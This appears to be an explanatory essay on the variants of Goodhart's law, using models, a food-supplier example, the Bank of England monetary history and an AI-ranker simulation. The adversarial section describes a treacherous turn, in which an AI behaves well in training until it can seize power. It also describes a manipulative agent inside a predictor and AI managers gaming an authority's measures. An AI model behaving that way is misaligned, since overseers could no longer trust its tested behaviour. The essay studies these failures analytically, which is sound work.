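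Coordination without communication is harder if each supplier must draw a whole unit or nothing. If each draws with probability 0.8, the total averages 80 units but exceeds 80 about 46% of the time. To get the risk below 1%, they would have to lower the probability to about 0.7, which leaves around 10 units of water unused on average. The planner who knows the limit does not need this margin.

Suppliers who know both the limit and the total may still exceed the limit, because each keeps its own profit but bears only part of the loss. In that case, the failure doesn't come from a misleading measure.

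Manheim's example is overfishing. Each group of fishers sees only its local waters, but the fish population collapses at a threshold that depends on everyone's combined catch, and it recovers very slowly. He notes that real fishers are usually selfish rather than cooperative, which makes the problem worse. He also cites a case on Amazon where just two simple pricing programs, each setting its price by a fixed rule based on the other's, raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

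Manheim adds that uncoordinated agents will probably find it easier and more rewarding to push on factors that nobody else is pushing on yet. A hundred firms would then spread across many variables, including some the regulator is not watching. But if each supplier had its own well, an unexpected limit would ruin one supplier at a time and the rest would have warning, while a planner that applied one mistaken model everywhere would ruin all of them at once.

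### Restraint

If a measure works only within a range, an optimizer can stop before it leaves that range. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and level of optimization beats acting with no information, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. But they prove only that such a level exists. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak, but only because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy.

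Another option is to keep extending the range where the measure works. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons k times during optimization, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and the retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the error.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does not require knowing where the breaking point is. The optimizer picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one:

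1. Start with a set of ordinary options, such as 100 food plans.
2. Score each one on the proxy.
3. Keep a top fraction, such as the best 10.
4. Choose one of these at random.

Suppose that, of the 100 plans, the one with the highest calculated profit would drain the aquifer. A planner that maximizes profit adopts it for certain, while a quantilizing planner adopts it one time in ten. In general, choosing at random from the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely as choosing at random from the whole set. The drawback is a lower average result. In the earlier example with equal amounts of merit and luck, the goal value averages about 1.22 instead of 1.77. The method also offers little protection if most of the top tenth is dangerous.

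A single optimizer can adopt quantilization on its own, because no rival will take its customers if it accepts a slightly lower score. Manheim agrees that methods like this can prevent accidental overoptimization and keep a system from exploiting others. But he says they do not effectively defend against agents that exploit the system, or against systemic failures that arise from interaction.

In the food example, a dishonest supplier who knows the rule could submit a dozen plans with invented profits and fill the planner's top tenth, so that a random choice among them always favors that supplier. The aquifer fails even if every supplier is honest and follows the rule. Suppose each supplier considers draws between 0 and 1 unit, keeps the top tenth and picks one at random. Every supplier then draws between 0.9 and 1 unit, and the total comes to about 95 units, enough to make the aquifer fail.

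A common rule could restore the protection against the aquifer's failure. If every supplier chose from the top half of its options, draws would average 0.75 and the total would almost certainly stay below 80. The rule would need enforcement, because a supplier that ignored it and drew a full unit would earn a third more than the average rival. In a market where the least profitable firms close, the suppliers that followed the rule would close first. Manheim cites Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to argue that such coordination is possible only when people anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism.

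A simple cap of 0.8 units each would do the same job and waste less water. Under either rule, the authority has to know roughly where the limit is, or it will do no better than the planner who drew all 100 units. It also has to measure each supplier's draw, which gives suppliers a reason to tamper with their meters.

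## Causal failure: changing the measure without changing the goal

Unlike regressional and extremal failure, causal failure requires an intervention. It can happen at perfectly ordinary values of the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model is accurate for a region without windmills. But windmills slow the wind, so if the regulator builds many in one area, the old relationship between place and wind speed no longer holds there. They point out that this can happen even if the regulator understands the original relationship correctly and with certainty, because building the windmills changes it.

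A regulator who foresaw the slowdown would build fewer windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant accordingly trace causal failures to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to a lack of foresight. Manheim's definition for a single agent requires a model that misrepresents causal relationships. The two accounts are compatible, since a regulator can know exactly how the wind blows today without having worked out how its own windmills will affect it.

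### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by what the regulator acts on. The food suppliers can illustrate all three. In the diagrams, each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

The regulator can act on a shared cause of the goal and the measure:

well-fed households ← cold storage → profit

Suppliers with good cold storage deliver fresher food and throw less away, so profitable suppliers tend to feed people better. Suppose the planner installs the best cold storage everywhere. Profit and nutrition both rise, but the remaining differences in profit come from things like rent, so profit no longer predicts which suppliers feed people best. If cold storage, the other influences on profit and the other influences on nutrition were independent and equally variable beforehand, the correlation between profit and nutrition across suppliers falls from 0.5 to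 zero. After that, choosing suppliers by profit would not improve nutrition.

The regulator can act on an intermediary, a step on the path from the goal to the measure:

well-fed households → repeat orders → profit

Households that eat well order again, and repeat orders bring in profit. If the planner renews every order automatically, profit rises whether or not anyone eats well, and nutrition may not change.

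In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure directly:

well-fed households → profit ← false entry in the accounts

The planner writes a higher profit into the accounts and nothing else changes. If it alters only some suppliers' accounts, profit becomes a worse guide but not a useless one.

### The sampling test

Garrabrant proposed a way to tell causal failure from the other three variants. Causal failure goes away if we only sample worlds in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of making it high. A basketball team that recruits tall players gets roughly the benefit predicted by the correlation between height and skill. A team that puts its existing players in high-heeled shoes makes them taller, but also slower and more likely to injure their feet.

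Choosing an algorithm by its score on some test inputs cannot cause this kind of failure, because the choice does not change how the algorithm performs. The score may still be misleading because of luck. Causal failure becomes possible once the chooser changes what it has chosen, as when a planner picks the ten windiest sites and builds windmills on them.

A planner that has to intervene can look for evidence that the proxy causes the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, because a correlation in reference data does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. In the food supplier example, the planner could change something at ten randomly chosen suppliers and then measure nutrition directly.

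By this test, one intervening actor is enough for a causal failure, as in the case of the regulator with the windmills, who has no rivals or opponents. Selection alone cannot produce causal failure, whether a planner or a market does the selecting. But that is true by definition, so it does not show that a market that only selects is any safer.

### Difficult cancellation

Suppose an AI manages one food supplier. Its goal is to keep customers well fed, and its proxy is the share of households that reorder each month. Each month, 90% of well-fed households and 40% of badly fed ones reorder. The supplier feeds 80% of its households well, so the overall reorder rate is also 80%.

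The manager then replaces its one-click cancellation with a long phone call, and four in ten of the households that would have left give up. Repeat orders rise to 88%. Under the old relationship, that figure would mean that 96% of households were well fed. The true figure is still 80%, and some badly fed households are now stuck with a supplier they wanted to leave. This is causal failure in a single optimizer, which intervened on the intermediary. (If the manager were doing it to impress a food authority that scored it on repeat orders, the case would fall under adversarial failure.)

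Now suppose nobody makes this decision. One hundred suppliers have policies that never change. Half of them feed 80% of their households well, and the other half feed 60% well. Ten suppliers, five from each half, happen to use ordering software that makes cancellation difficult.

| Suppliers | Cancellation | Households that reorder | Well fed, according to the old relationship | Well fed in fact |
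|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Difficult | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| 5 | Difficult | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| 45 | Easy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 45 | Easy | 70% | 60% | 60% |

If the market keeps the ten suppliers with the most repeat orders, it keeps exactly the ten that make cancellation difficult. Judging by their repeat orders, these ten feed 90% of households well on average. They actually feed 70% well, which is the average for all 100 suppliers, so the selection did not improve nutrition. If cancellation had been easy everywhere, the ten survivors would have fed 80% well.

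Households are stuck for the same reason as before, but this is not causal failure, because no supplier changed anything. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it an "ignored additional cause", meaning that something other than the goal affects the measure and whoever selects on the measure has not allowed for it. If this cause is distributed like the error the selector already expected, the result is a worse case of regressional failure. That would be true if the difficulty of cancelling roughly followed a bell curve across suppliers. If the cause is distributed differently, Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as extremal failure, because the selector's model was too simple. An on-or-off feature found at ten suppliers in 100, as in the table, is probably extremal failure.

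Competition can therefore produce the same outcome as a causal failure without anyone intervening. The variants differ in how the harm arises, but the harm itself may be identical. A rule that every supplier must offer easy cancellation would fix both cases. A rule against changing the terms of existing contracts would stop the manager but would not prevent the harm caused by competition.

The two routes are also hard to tell apart from outside. In the market case, the share of suppliers with difficult cancellation rises from 10% to 100%, as it would if 90 managers had rewritten their terms. An investigator would have to follow individual suppliers to find out whether those with easy cancellation changed their terms or closed.

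The one real difference between the routes is that a manager can invent a cancellation procedure that no supplier has ever used, while a market that only selects among suppliers is limited to what some supplier already does. That limit disappears if new firms copy successful ones imperfectly.

### How careless laboratories take over

The model of science by Smaldino and McElreath works this way. They simulated 100 laboratories. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort e, which runs from 1 to 100 and measures how rigorously it works. Effort slows a laboratory down but protects it from false positives. At each step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

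h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

and if the hypothesis it tests is false, it gets a positive result anyway with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals always publish positive results on new hypotheses and never publish negative ones. After each step, the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories closes. Of another ten drawn at random, the one with the highest accumulated payoff from publishing founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, apart from occasional small random changes.

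All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The formulas give the following results for a laboratory that studies only new hypotheses for 100 steps:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

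The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers. It even publishes more true findings, because it works faster, but readers would have to separate them from 60 false ones.

When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant and let effort vary, effort declined and false findings accumulated. When they held effort constant and let power vary, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 100%, so every study got a positive result. They consider this second case unrealistic because no laboratory could get away with it. The results are averages over 50 runs of a million steps each.

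No laboratory in the model changes its methods to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, not because individual animals stretched their necks.

They also tested whether replication would stop the decline. In these runs, a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a publication if another laboratory failed to replicate its result. Effort declined more slowly but eventually fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. A few careless laboratories always escaped detection, and they had the highest payoffs and therefore the most successors.

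For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Kohrt rebuilt the model from its published description before looking at the original code. The main results held, except where a coding error in the original had prevented a laboratory's tendency to replicate from affecting its success. In the corrected model, laboratories first turn almost entirely to quick, careless replications because these are easy to publish, then return to new hypotheses once effort has fallen far enough. Effort still collapses, and the false-positive rate still rises to 0.67. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a correction and said that it did not affect their conclusions.

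Smaldino and McElreath think their conclusion would hold if negative results were harder to publish or if lower effort increased output, but they did not present a full sensitivity analysis. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) extended the model to ask how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to slow the decline. They found that open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the decline.

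The model is weaker evidence for a Goodhart effect than for the spread of bad methods. A Goodhart effect requires a measure that was useful before anyone optimized it. The laboratories all start identical, and among laboratories of equal power, those that take less care publish more. Publication counts were therefore never a good guide to rigor in the simulation. They may be in real science, because talented researchers may both publish more and do better work, but the model leaves out talent.

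The historical evidence does not show which route science took. Across 44 reviews of published research, statistical power stayed flat for 60 years, and the average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%. The record would look the same if scientists had deliberately run small studies to publish more, which would have been causal failure, or adversarial failure if they were gaming the hiring committees. Smaldino and McElreath say that reality is probably a mixture and that the available evidence cannot settle the matter. Manheim cites their work as a case in which "academics find novel ways to degrade statistical rigor", which sounds like intervention, but the scientists in their model do not look for such ways.

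### When people respond to a policy

A policy can also break a relationship when people change their behavior in response. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. These models describe how people behaved in the past, but people choose how to act based on the policy they expect. Marcellino and Salmon quote his conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." They note that a number of economists accept this almost without question, while many others ignore it.

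The standard example is the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might try to reduce unemployment by permanently raising inflation. But firms would come to expect the higher inflation and account for it when setting wages and hiring, so the gain in employment could disappear.

Something similar could happen to the food authority. Suppose that for years a fall in suppliers' stocks has reliably predicted a shortage, and the authority starts importing food whenever stocks get low. Suppliers then have less reason to avoid running out, so they keep smaller stocks all the time, and low stocks no longer predict a shortage as they used to. AI managers might make this change within days of the policy's announcement, leaving the authority little time to notice.

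It is debatable whether this failure is causal or adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversarial failure broadly, as a collapse caused by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, which would include the suppliers' response. Under the narrower definition used here, the agent must exploit someone's reliance on the proxy. A supplier that cuts its stocks because shortages have become less costly does not do that, since it would also cut them if a neighboring region started selling cheap food at short notice. But a supplier would be exploiting the authority's reliance on the measure if it hid its stock to trigger imports and then resold them.

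By this test, most of the responses Lucas described belong under causal failure. Unlike causal failure in general, they need at least two actors, because someone has to respond to the policy. But the second actor does not have to be a competitor. If a single supplier held all the region's stocks, its response alone would be enough to make the authority's forecasts wrong.

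## Adversarial failure: a second agent that exploits the measure

In adversarial failure, one agent breaks another agent's measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write that agents with different goals create failures "following any of the earlier paradigms", meaning the other three variants. An adversary can enlarge the error, push the world into a range where the measure stops working, or intervene on the measure.

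### With and without a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator gave the agent an incentive.

In adversarial misalignment, an agent has a goal that the regulator does not know about or does not guard against, and the regulator has offered it no incentive. The agent shapes the options knowing that the regulator will later choose among them by the measure. The main model of this is named after Campbell's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

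An agent can exploit a measure just by making it noisier. In one of Manheim's models, an opponent wants the exact opposite of what its victim wants and knows where the victim's measure is least reliable. Suppose a snack importer, which sells most where people eat badly, steers the food planner toward 100 plans whose profits depend heavily on luck, so that the variance of the error is 9 instead of 1. The winning plan's score then averages about 7.9 instead of 3.55, while its goal value averages about 0.79 instead of 1.77. The importer has made regressional failure more severe.

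In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for scoring well, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. A normal cobra effect is a causal failure that the agent produces by finding and changing a cause of the measure that was previously constant or unobserved. As long as nobody bred cobras, the number of dead ones reflected how many snakes people had caught. The manager who made cancellation difficult would be another example if a food authority had scored the manager on repeat orders.

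In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the reward by selecting among cases without changing any of them. If a supplier with 20 branches can choose which one the authority audits, it might pick the one that had the luckiest year. A developer does the same to readers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard when it tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score.

Manheim's later list for systems of several agents includes two more direct attacks. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds false evidence, such as fake reviews, to a victim that learns from data, or hides true evidence, for example by discouraging the least satisfied customers from posting reviews. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite the victim's reward function or change its outputs. Goal co-option replaces the measure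 outright, so it has as much to do with computer security as with Goodhart's law.

### Campbell's law in eight states

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, the regulator's measure is its goal plus another factor, X, and the agent's measure is its own goal multiplied by X. A small example with invented numbers shows why an agent would want such a measure.

Suppose the food planner chooses from a list of plans that a broker compiles. The planner's goal is +1 if a plan feeds people well and −1 otherwise. X is luck, such as a cheap lease, and is +2 or −2. The broker's goal is +1 if a plan uses the broker's own trucks and −1 otherwise. All eight combinations are equally likely. The broker removes every plan for which its own goal times X is negative, and the planner then picks the remaining plan with the highest score.

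| Planner's goal | Luck (X) | Broker's goal | Score (M) | Does the broker keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +1 | 3 | Yes |
| +1 | +2 | −1 | 3 | No |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | +2 | −1 | 1 | No |
| +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | No |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −2 | +1 | −3 | No |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Yes |

Two of the four remaining plans use the broker's trucks and two do not, so the broker's rule has gained it nothing on average, and an auditor who checked the list for favoritism would find none. But the planner picks the only remaining plan with a score of 3, and that plan uses the trucks. Without the broker's rule, the planner would have had two plans with a score of 3 and would have chosen the one with the trucks half the time. Manheim calls the agent's measure "a purely parasitic choice", because it is useless to the agent unless the regulator selects afterward.

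The planner has not lost anything yet, since the chosen plan still feeds people well. It loses only if its goal conflicts with the broker's. Garrabrant's original account of the variant assumes that the goals conflict, because both sides depend on the same resources. Suppose the broker's trucks have no refrigeration, so every plan that uses them feeds people badly and every other plan feeds them well. Only four of the eight combinations are now possible. If the broker did not interfere, the planner would pick a lucky plan without the trucks, with a score of 3 and a goal value of +1. The broker removes that plan. It keeps a lucky plan with its trucks, which scores 1, and an unlucky plan without them, which scores −1. The planner picks the first and gets a goal value of −1, the worst possible.

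This failure requires luck to affect the score more than merit does. If X were +0.5 or −0.5, the plan with the trucks would score −0.5 and the plan without them 0.5, so the planner would choose correctly. The broker must also control the whole list. If a second, honest broker could submit the lucky plan without the trucks, the planner would pick it, so adding a participant can protect the measure.

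### Two agents are enough

The example has one planner and one broker, and neither has a competitor. The broker needs a different goal, some knowledge of how the planner chooses, and influence over the options, but it does not need rivals.

Manheim's real-world example is Enron, the American energy company. Some electricity grids set prices with an optimization program whose criteria are known. The owner of a power line or plant can schedule maintenance so that the program sets prices that favor the owner, which Manheim says Enron did legally. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an earlier version of his list, Manheim wrote that most of his examples involved two parties and that he could not find a failure that needed three or more, but his published paper allows that more specific kinds of failure might appear with more agents.

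Two of Garrabrant's examples make it unclear whether adversarial failure requires two separate systems. In the first, a developer wants an AI that will always do what people want. The proxy is whether it does so in training, where it has too little power to take over. An AI with some other goal then has a reason to behave well until it can take power, a change of behavior that AI researchers call a treacherous turn. This can happen even if the developer has no rivals and no outsider is trying to fool it, because the second agent came out of the developer's own search.

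Garrabrant's other example involves an idealized predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start (the universal prior) and then favors the programs that predict well. Some programs might contain agents that reason about the predictor. Such a program could predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, then make false predictions that manipulate whoever acts on them. All of this happens inside one calculation. Nobody can build this predictor, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, so the example is a warning about very broad searches.

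Both examples still involve two conflicting goals. Adversarial failure therefore requires two agents if anything that pursues a goal counts as an agent, but it does not require two companies or two separately deployed AI systems.

This also makes it hard for an outside observer to tell how many agents are involved. Suppose an AI manager performs perfectly in trials and later leaves a district without food. It may have learned a rule that works only under trial conditions, which would be extremal failure. Or it may have performed well because good results would get it chosen, which would be adversarial failure. The trial records could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer would have to test whether the manager behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody will rely on the results.

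Garrabrant thinks we understand very little about how to avoid adversarial failure. He suggests, among other things, choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it extremely hard, which leaves an adversary little room. Suppose somebody with a complicated goal that includes going to Mars runs a broad search for plans. An adversary in the search might suggest building a superintelligence that gets them there and then kills them. If the search looks only for the fastest trip, anything extra slows the plan down, so a plan without it wins. But the fastest trip may involve acceleration that no passenger can survive, which would replace the adversarial failure with an extremal one. Garrabrant stresses that this approach is not a good plan.

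### What a crowd adds

Competition changes what happens to agents that refuse to exploit the measure. Suppose the planner gives contracts to the 10 most profitable of 100 suppliers, and suppliers without contracts close. Merit and luck each have a variance of 1, as before. Any supplier can falsify its accounts to add 2 units to its reported profit, and nobody checks.

If all the suppliers are honest, each has a 10% chance of a contract. If only one cheats, its chance is about 55%. If all but one cheat, the honest supplier's chance is about 0.4%. A supplier with no competitors and a conscientious manager could stay honest and stay open, but in this market honest suppliers disappear even if most managers would prefer not to cheat.

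If cheating is free and equally easy for everyone, the planner does worse when some suppliers cheat than when all of them do. When half the suppliers falsify their accounts, they win about 95% of the contracts, and the average goal value of the chosen suppliers falls from about 1.22 to 1.04. When they all do it, every score rises by 2 and the ranking is the same as when they were all honest, so the average returns to 1.22, although the planner now overestimates everyone's profit. If cheating instead takes money away from food and lowers each supplier's goal value by half a unit, the average ends up at 0.72 when they all cheat, and any supplier that stopped alone would lose contracts to the others.

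### The banks behind Goodhart's law

The case behind Goodhart's original remark shows how competition can affect a measure, although it is a less clear example of adversarial failure than people often assume. Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when its economists had equations that predicted the amount of money in the economy from incomes, prices and interest rates. In 1972 one of the economists judged such equations accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.

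A 1971 reform ended the large British banks' interest-rate cartel and the government's caps on bank lending. In a 1974 Bank of England research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and compared their predictions with the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of them. In eight, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. M1, a narrow measure that leaves out time deposits, mostly matched the predictions. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1 rose by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

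Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, blames much of this on the gap between the interest rates that banks charged and paid. Banks competing for market share offered more for deposits and kept lending rates low. At times the deposit rate was higher than the lending rate, so companies could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. Bankers and officials called this the merry-go-round, and it increased lending and M3 with little significance for the real economy. The Bank could order banks to place special deposits with it, which should have left them short of funds, but this made them bid harder for deposits and narrowed the gap further.

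The cartel had kept the gap constant throughout the earlier period, so the equations could not show its effect. In a normal cobra effect, too, somebody changes a cause of the measure that used to be constant. But the banks wanted market share, and nobody was rewarding them for a higher M3. *The long road to 1981*, a study of official papers, finds that the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control before 1974 and began to take monetary targets seriously only from 1975, so the banks could hardly have been exploiting such a target before then. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind the original law, but by the definition used here, the events of 1971 to 1973 were mostly causal failure, in which people responded to a change of policy.

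Competition was probably essential to this failure, since the same banks had not narrowed the gap while they had a cartel. The evidence is not conclusive, because the reform removed the lending caps at the same time. The equations improved when Hacche added the interest rate on large deposits, but some errors remained. At the end of 1973 Goodhart devised a remedy, nicknamed the corset, that penalized banks for bidding for additional interest-bearing deposits. It limited competition between the banks and left M3 as the measure.

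An earlier episode in Goodhart's account is closer to adversarial failure. In 1969 the Treasury wanted figures on how much credit the banks had promised but not yet lent. The banks' chief executives discouraged the request, saying that the figures would be useless as an early indicator. They also strongly suspected that officials would soon use the figures to control the total, and Goodhart writes that they were right. The banks resisted supplying a measure because they expected it to become a target. This resembles Manheim's input filtering, but it was done openly and was fairly mild.

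### Rewriting documents for an AI ranker

Garrabrant suggests that keeping a measure secret may help against adversaries that are not superintelligent. But agents can often work out a secret measure by studying who succeeds. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026; a different Gao from the one who studied reward models) simulated this with documents that an AI model ranks, to study what happens when many people keep rewriting their web pages so that AI search tools will choose them as sources.

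The simulation covered six subjects, three with product recommendations and three with questions to answer. Each had 20 queries with 5 to 10 competing documents. In each of 20 rounds:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times in different orders, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success.
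3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to look more like the winners on those features. It had instructions to preserve the facts and invent nothing.

Every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers then calculated the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winners' profile. The results are averages over five runs.

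| Subject | Correlation at the start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between looking like a winner and document quality fell in all six subjects, by 0.068 on average, while quality mostly held steady and rose a little in retail.

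To check whether rewriting alone caused this, the researchers also had the rewriter aim at randomly chosen features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the rewriter aimed at the winners' features. The debate comparison is hard to interpret because the random version started from a correlation of 0.009 and the main version from 0.104.

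The results also call for caution because the correlations were small from the beginning, so closeness to the winners' profile was never a good guide to quality. The correlations also fluctuated widely. In news, the correlation reached 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060. The quality scores come from a model whose ratings correlated only moderately (0.58) with those of three human judges on 60 documents.

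The experiment gives some evidence that many agents responding to the same measure can weaken it without any of them planning to. Each simulated writer reacted to the latest winners and ignored what its competitors might do next. But the experiment does not test whether competition forces writers to do this, because no writer went out of business. The researchers also did not vary the number of writers, so the experiment cannot show whether a single writer would have had the same effect. Finally, they kept the ranking model fixed, whereas a real search company could retrain its model once it noticed the problem.

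### Is this a separate kind of failure?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post about Garrabrant's original scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also points out that regressional and extremal failure are defined statistically, while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap and together cover everything. The post's author later accepted the mixed definitions as probably the best available, because no single formalism seems to cover all the cases, but still wanted to subdivide the adversarial category. One proposed group was cases of corrupted information, as when executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae inflated earnings reports because their bonuses depended on them.

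In a comment on the post, Manheim answered that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The broker in the eight-state example fits this description because it exploits an ordinary error in the planner's measure.

Another reply is to treat the other agents as part of the causal system. Strategic classification, which Gao and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and others, studies agents who change their observable features in response to a decision rule. Suppose the food authority renews the contract of any supplier that reports a profit of at least 3. A contract is worth 2 units to a supplier, and each unit of profit costs 1 unit to fake. Every supplier with a true profit of at least 1 will then report at least 3. An authority that foresees this can raise the cutoff to 5. Only suppliers with a true profit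 of at least 3 will find that cutoff worth reaching, so the authority renews exactly the contracts it originally wanted to renew.

On this view, announcing the cutoff is an intervention that changes how profit relates to reports. The authority made the same mistake as the regulator who forgot that windmills slow the wind. The failure doesn't need a separate category or many suppliers, since the calculation is the same for one supplier as for 100.

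However, the higher cutoff forces some suppliers that the authority wants to keep to cheat. A supplier with a true profit of 4 now has to fake a unit of profit to keep its contract. The authority also has to know how much faking costs. If a supplier's AI manager finds a way to fake profit at a tenth of the cost, a cutoff of 5 will let through suppliers that are making large losses. Unlike the wind, the manager has a reason to search for errors in the authority's model, and a better model of its current methods does not remove that reason.

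## Competitive harms in which no measure fails, and competition that corrects bad measures

Competition can do damage even when every measure is accurate and nobody cheats. In the earlier aquifer example, the 100 food suppliers drew too much water because they did not know the limit or could not see the total. Suppose now that they all know the aquifer can supply 80 units without harm, and that they can read one another's meters.

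### A correct calculation that ruins everyone

This time the damage is gradual. Each unit of water earns 1 for the firm that draws it. Each unit beyond 80 also costs the 100 firms 5 in total, because wells have to go deeper and the water gets saltier. The firms share this cost equally, so a firm that draws one of these units pays 0.05 and gains 0.95 overall, while the group loses 4.

If each supplier can draw either 0.8 units or 1 unit, profits work out as follows:

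| What the suppliers do | Profit of a firm drawing 0.8 | Profit of a firm drawing 1 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All draw 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 80 |
| Half draw 0.8 and half draw 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40 |
| All draw 1 | – | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 100 suppliers earns 0.19 more by drawing 1 unit than by drawing 0.8, whatever the others do. So they all draw 1 unit, and each earns nothing, but would have earned 0.8 if all had drawn 0.8. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

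No measure has failed here, because each firm wants profit, measures profit and predicts it correctly. Better data or a cleverer AI manager would therefore not help.

A single owner of all 100 suppliers would bear the whole cost of 5 for each extra unit and stop at 80 units. If the suppliers merged into n firms of equal size, each extra unit would cost every firm 5/n, so a firm would gain by drawing one only if n were greater than 5. With four firms, a firm would lose 0.25 on each extra unit it drew, and with six it would gain about 0.17. Unlike any of the four variants of Goodhart's law, this harm cannot occur without several competitors.

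The result changes if the damage falls on farmers in a neighboring region. The 100 suppliers together then gain 1 from every extra unit, so a single owner scored on profit would also keep drawing. Imagining a merger is therefore a useful test. If one owner with the same measure would still cause the harm, competition is not necessary for it, and the cause is probably something the measure leaves out. If one owner would stop, the harm comes from dividing the decision among firms that each bear only part of the damage.

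### Clashes between agents that want the same thing

Manheim defines a coordination failure as one in which several agents "clash despite having potentially compatible goals". The aquifer fits because every supplier would prefer that they all draw 0.8 units. His earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, lists the overuse of public goods under the same heading.

The model in his published paper concerns waste rather than overuse. Each agent has a limited budget. It spends part of the budget bidding for a share of a fixed resource and the rest on using its share. If agent i bids cᵢ, it receives

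cᵢ / (sum of all bids)

of the resource. Each agent's goal is the total benefit from everyone's use of the resource, including the other agents' use. Money spent on bids only moves shares from one agent to another, while money spent on using the resource can benefit them all.

Suppose two suppliers both want as many well-fed households as possible. Each has 10 units of money, and they bid for farmland. Each expects little competition and thinks it would use the land slightly better than the other, so each bids 4. They get half the land each, as they would have if each had bid 1. If each unit of money left over for farming feeds one household, they feed 12 households instead of 18.

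In a second version of the model, all the agents have identical reward functions and still overspend if they do not coordinate. Manheim cites work in welfare economics for this result rather than deriving it. The result seems to depend on the agents lacking some information. If the two suppliers knew that they shared a goal and farmed equally well, neither would have a reason to bid, because it would not matter who held the land. In the aquifer example, by contrast, the suppliers know everything relevant and overdraw anyway.

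Information alone may not prevent competitive harm when agents' preferences differ. In Manheim's example, research spending in every field may benefit everyone, but scientists who value different fields compete for the same money, and the effort they put into grant applications leaves less for their research. He says this sometimes causes a net loss. A less capable agent may also win resources and then use them badly.

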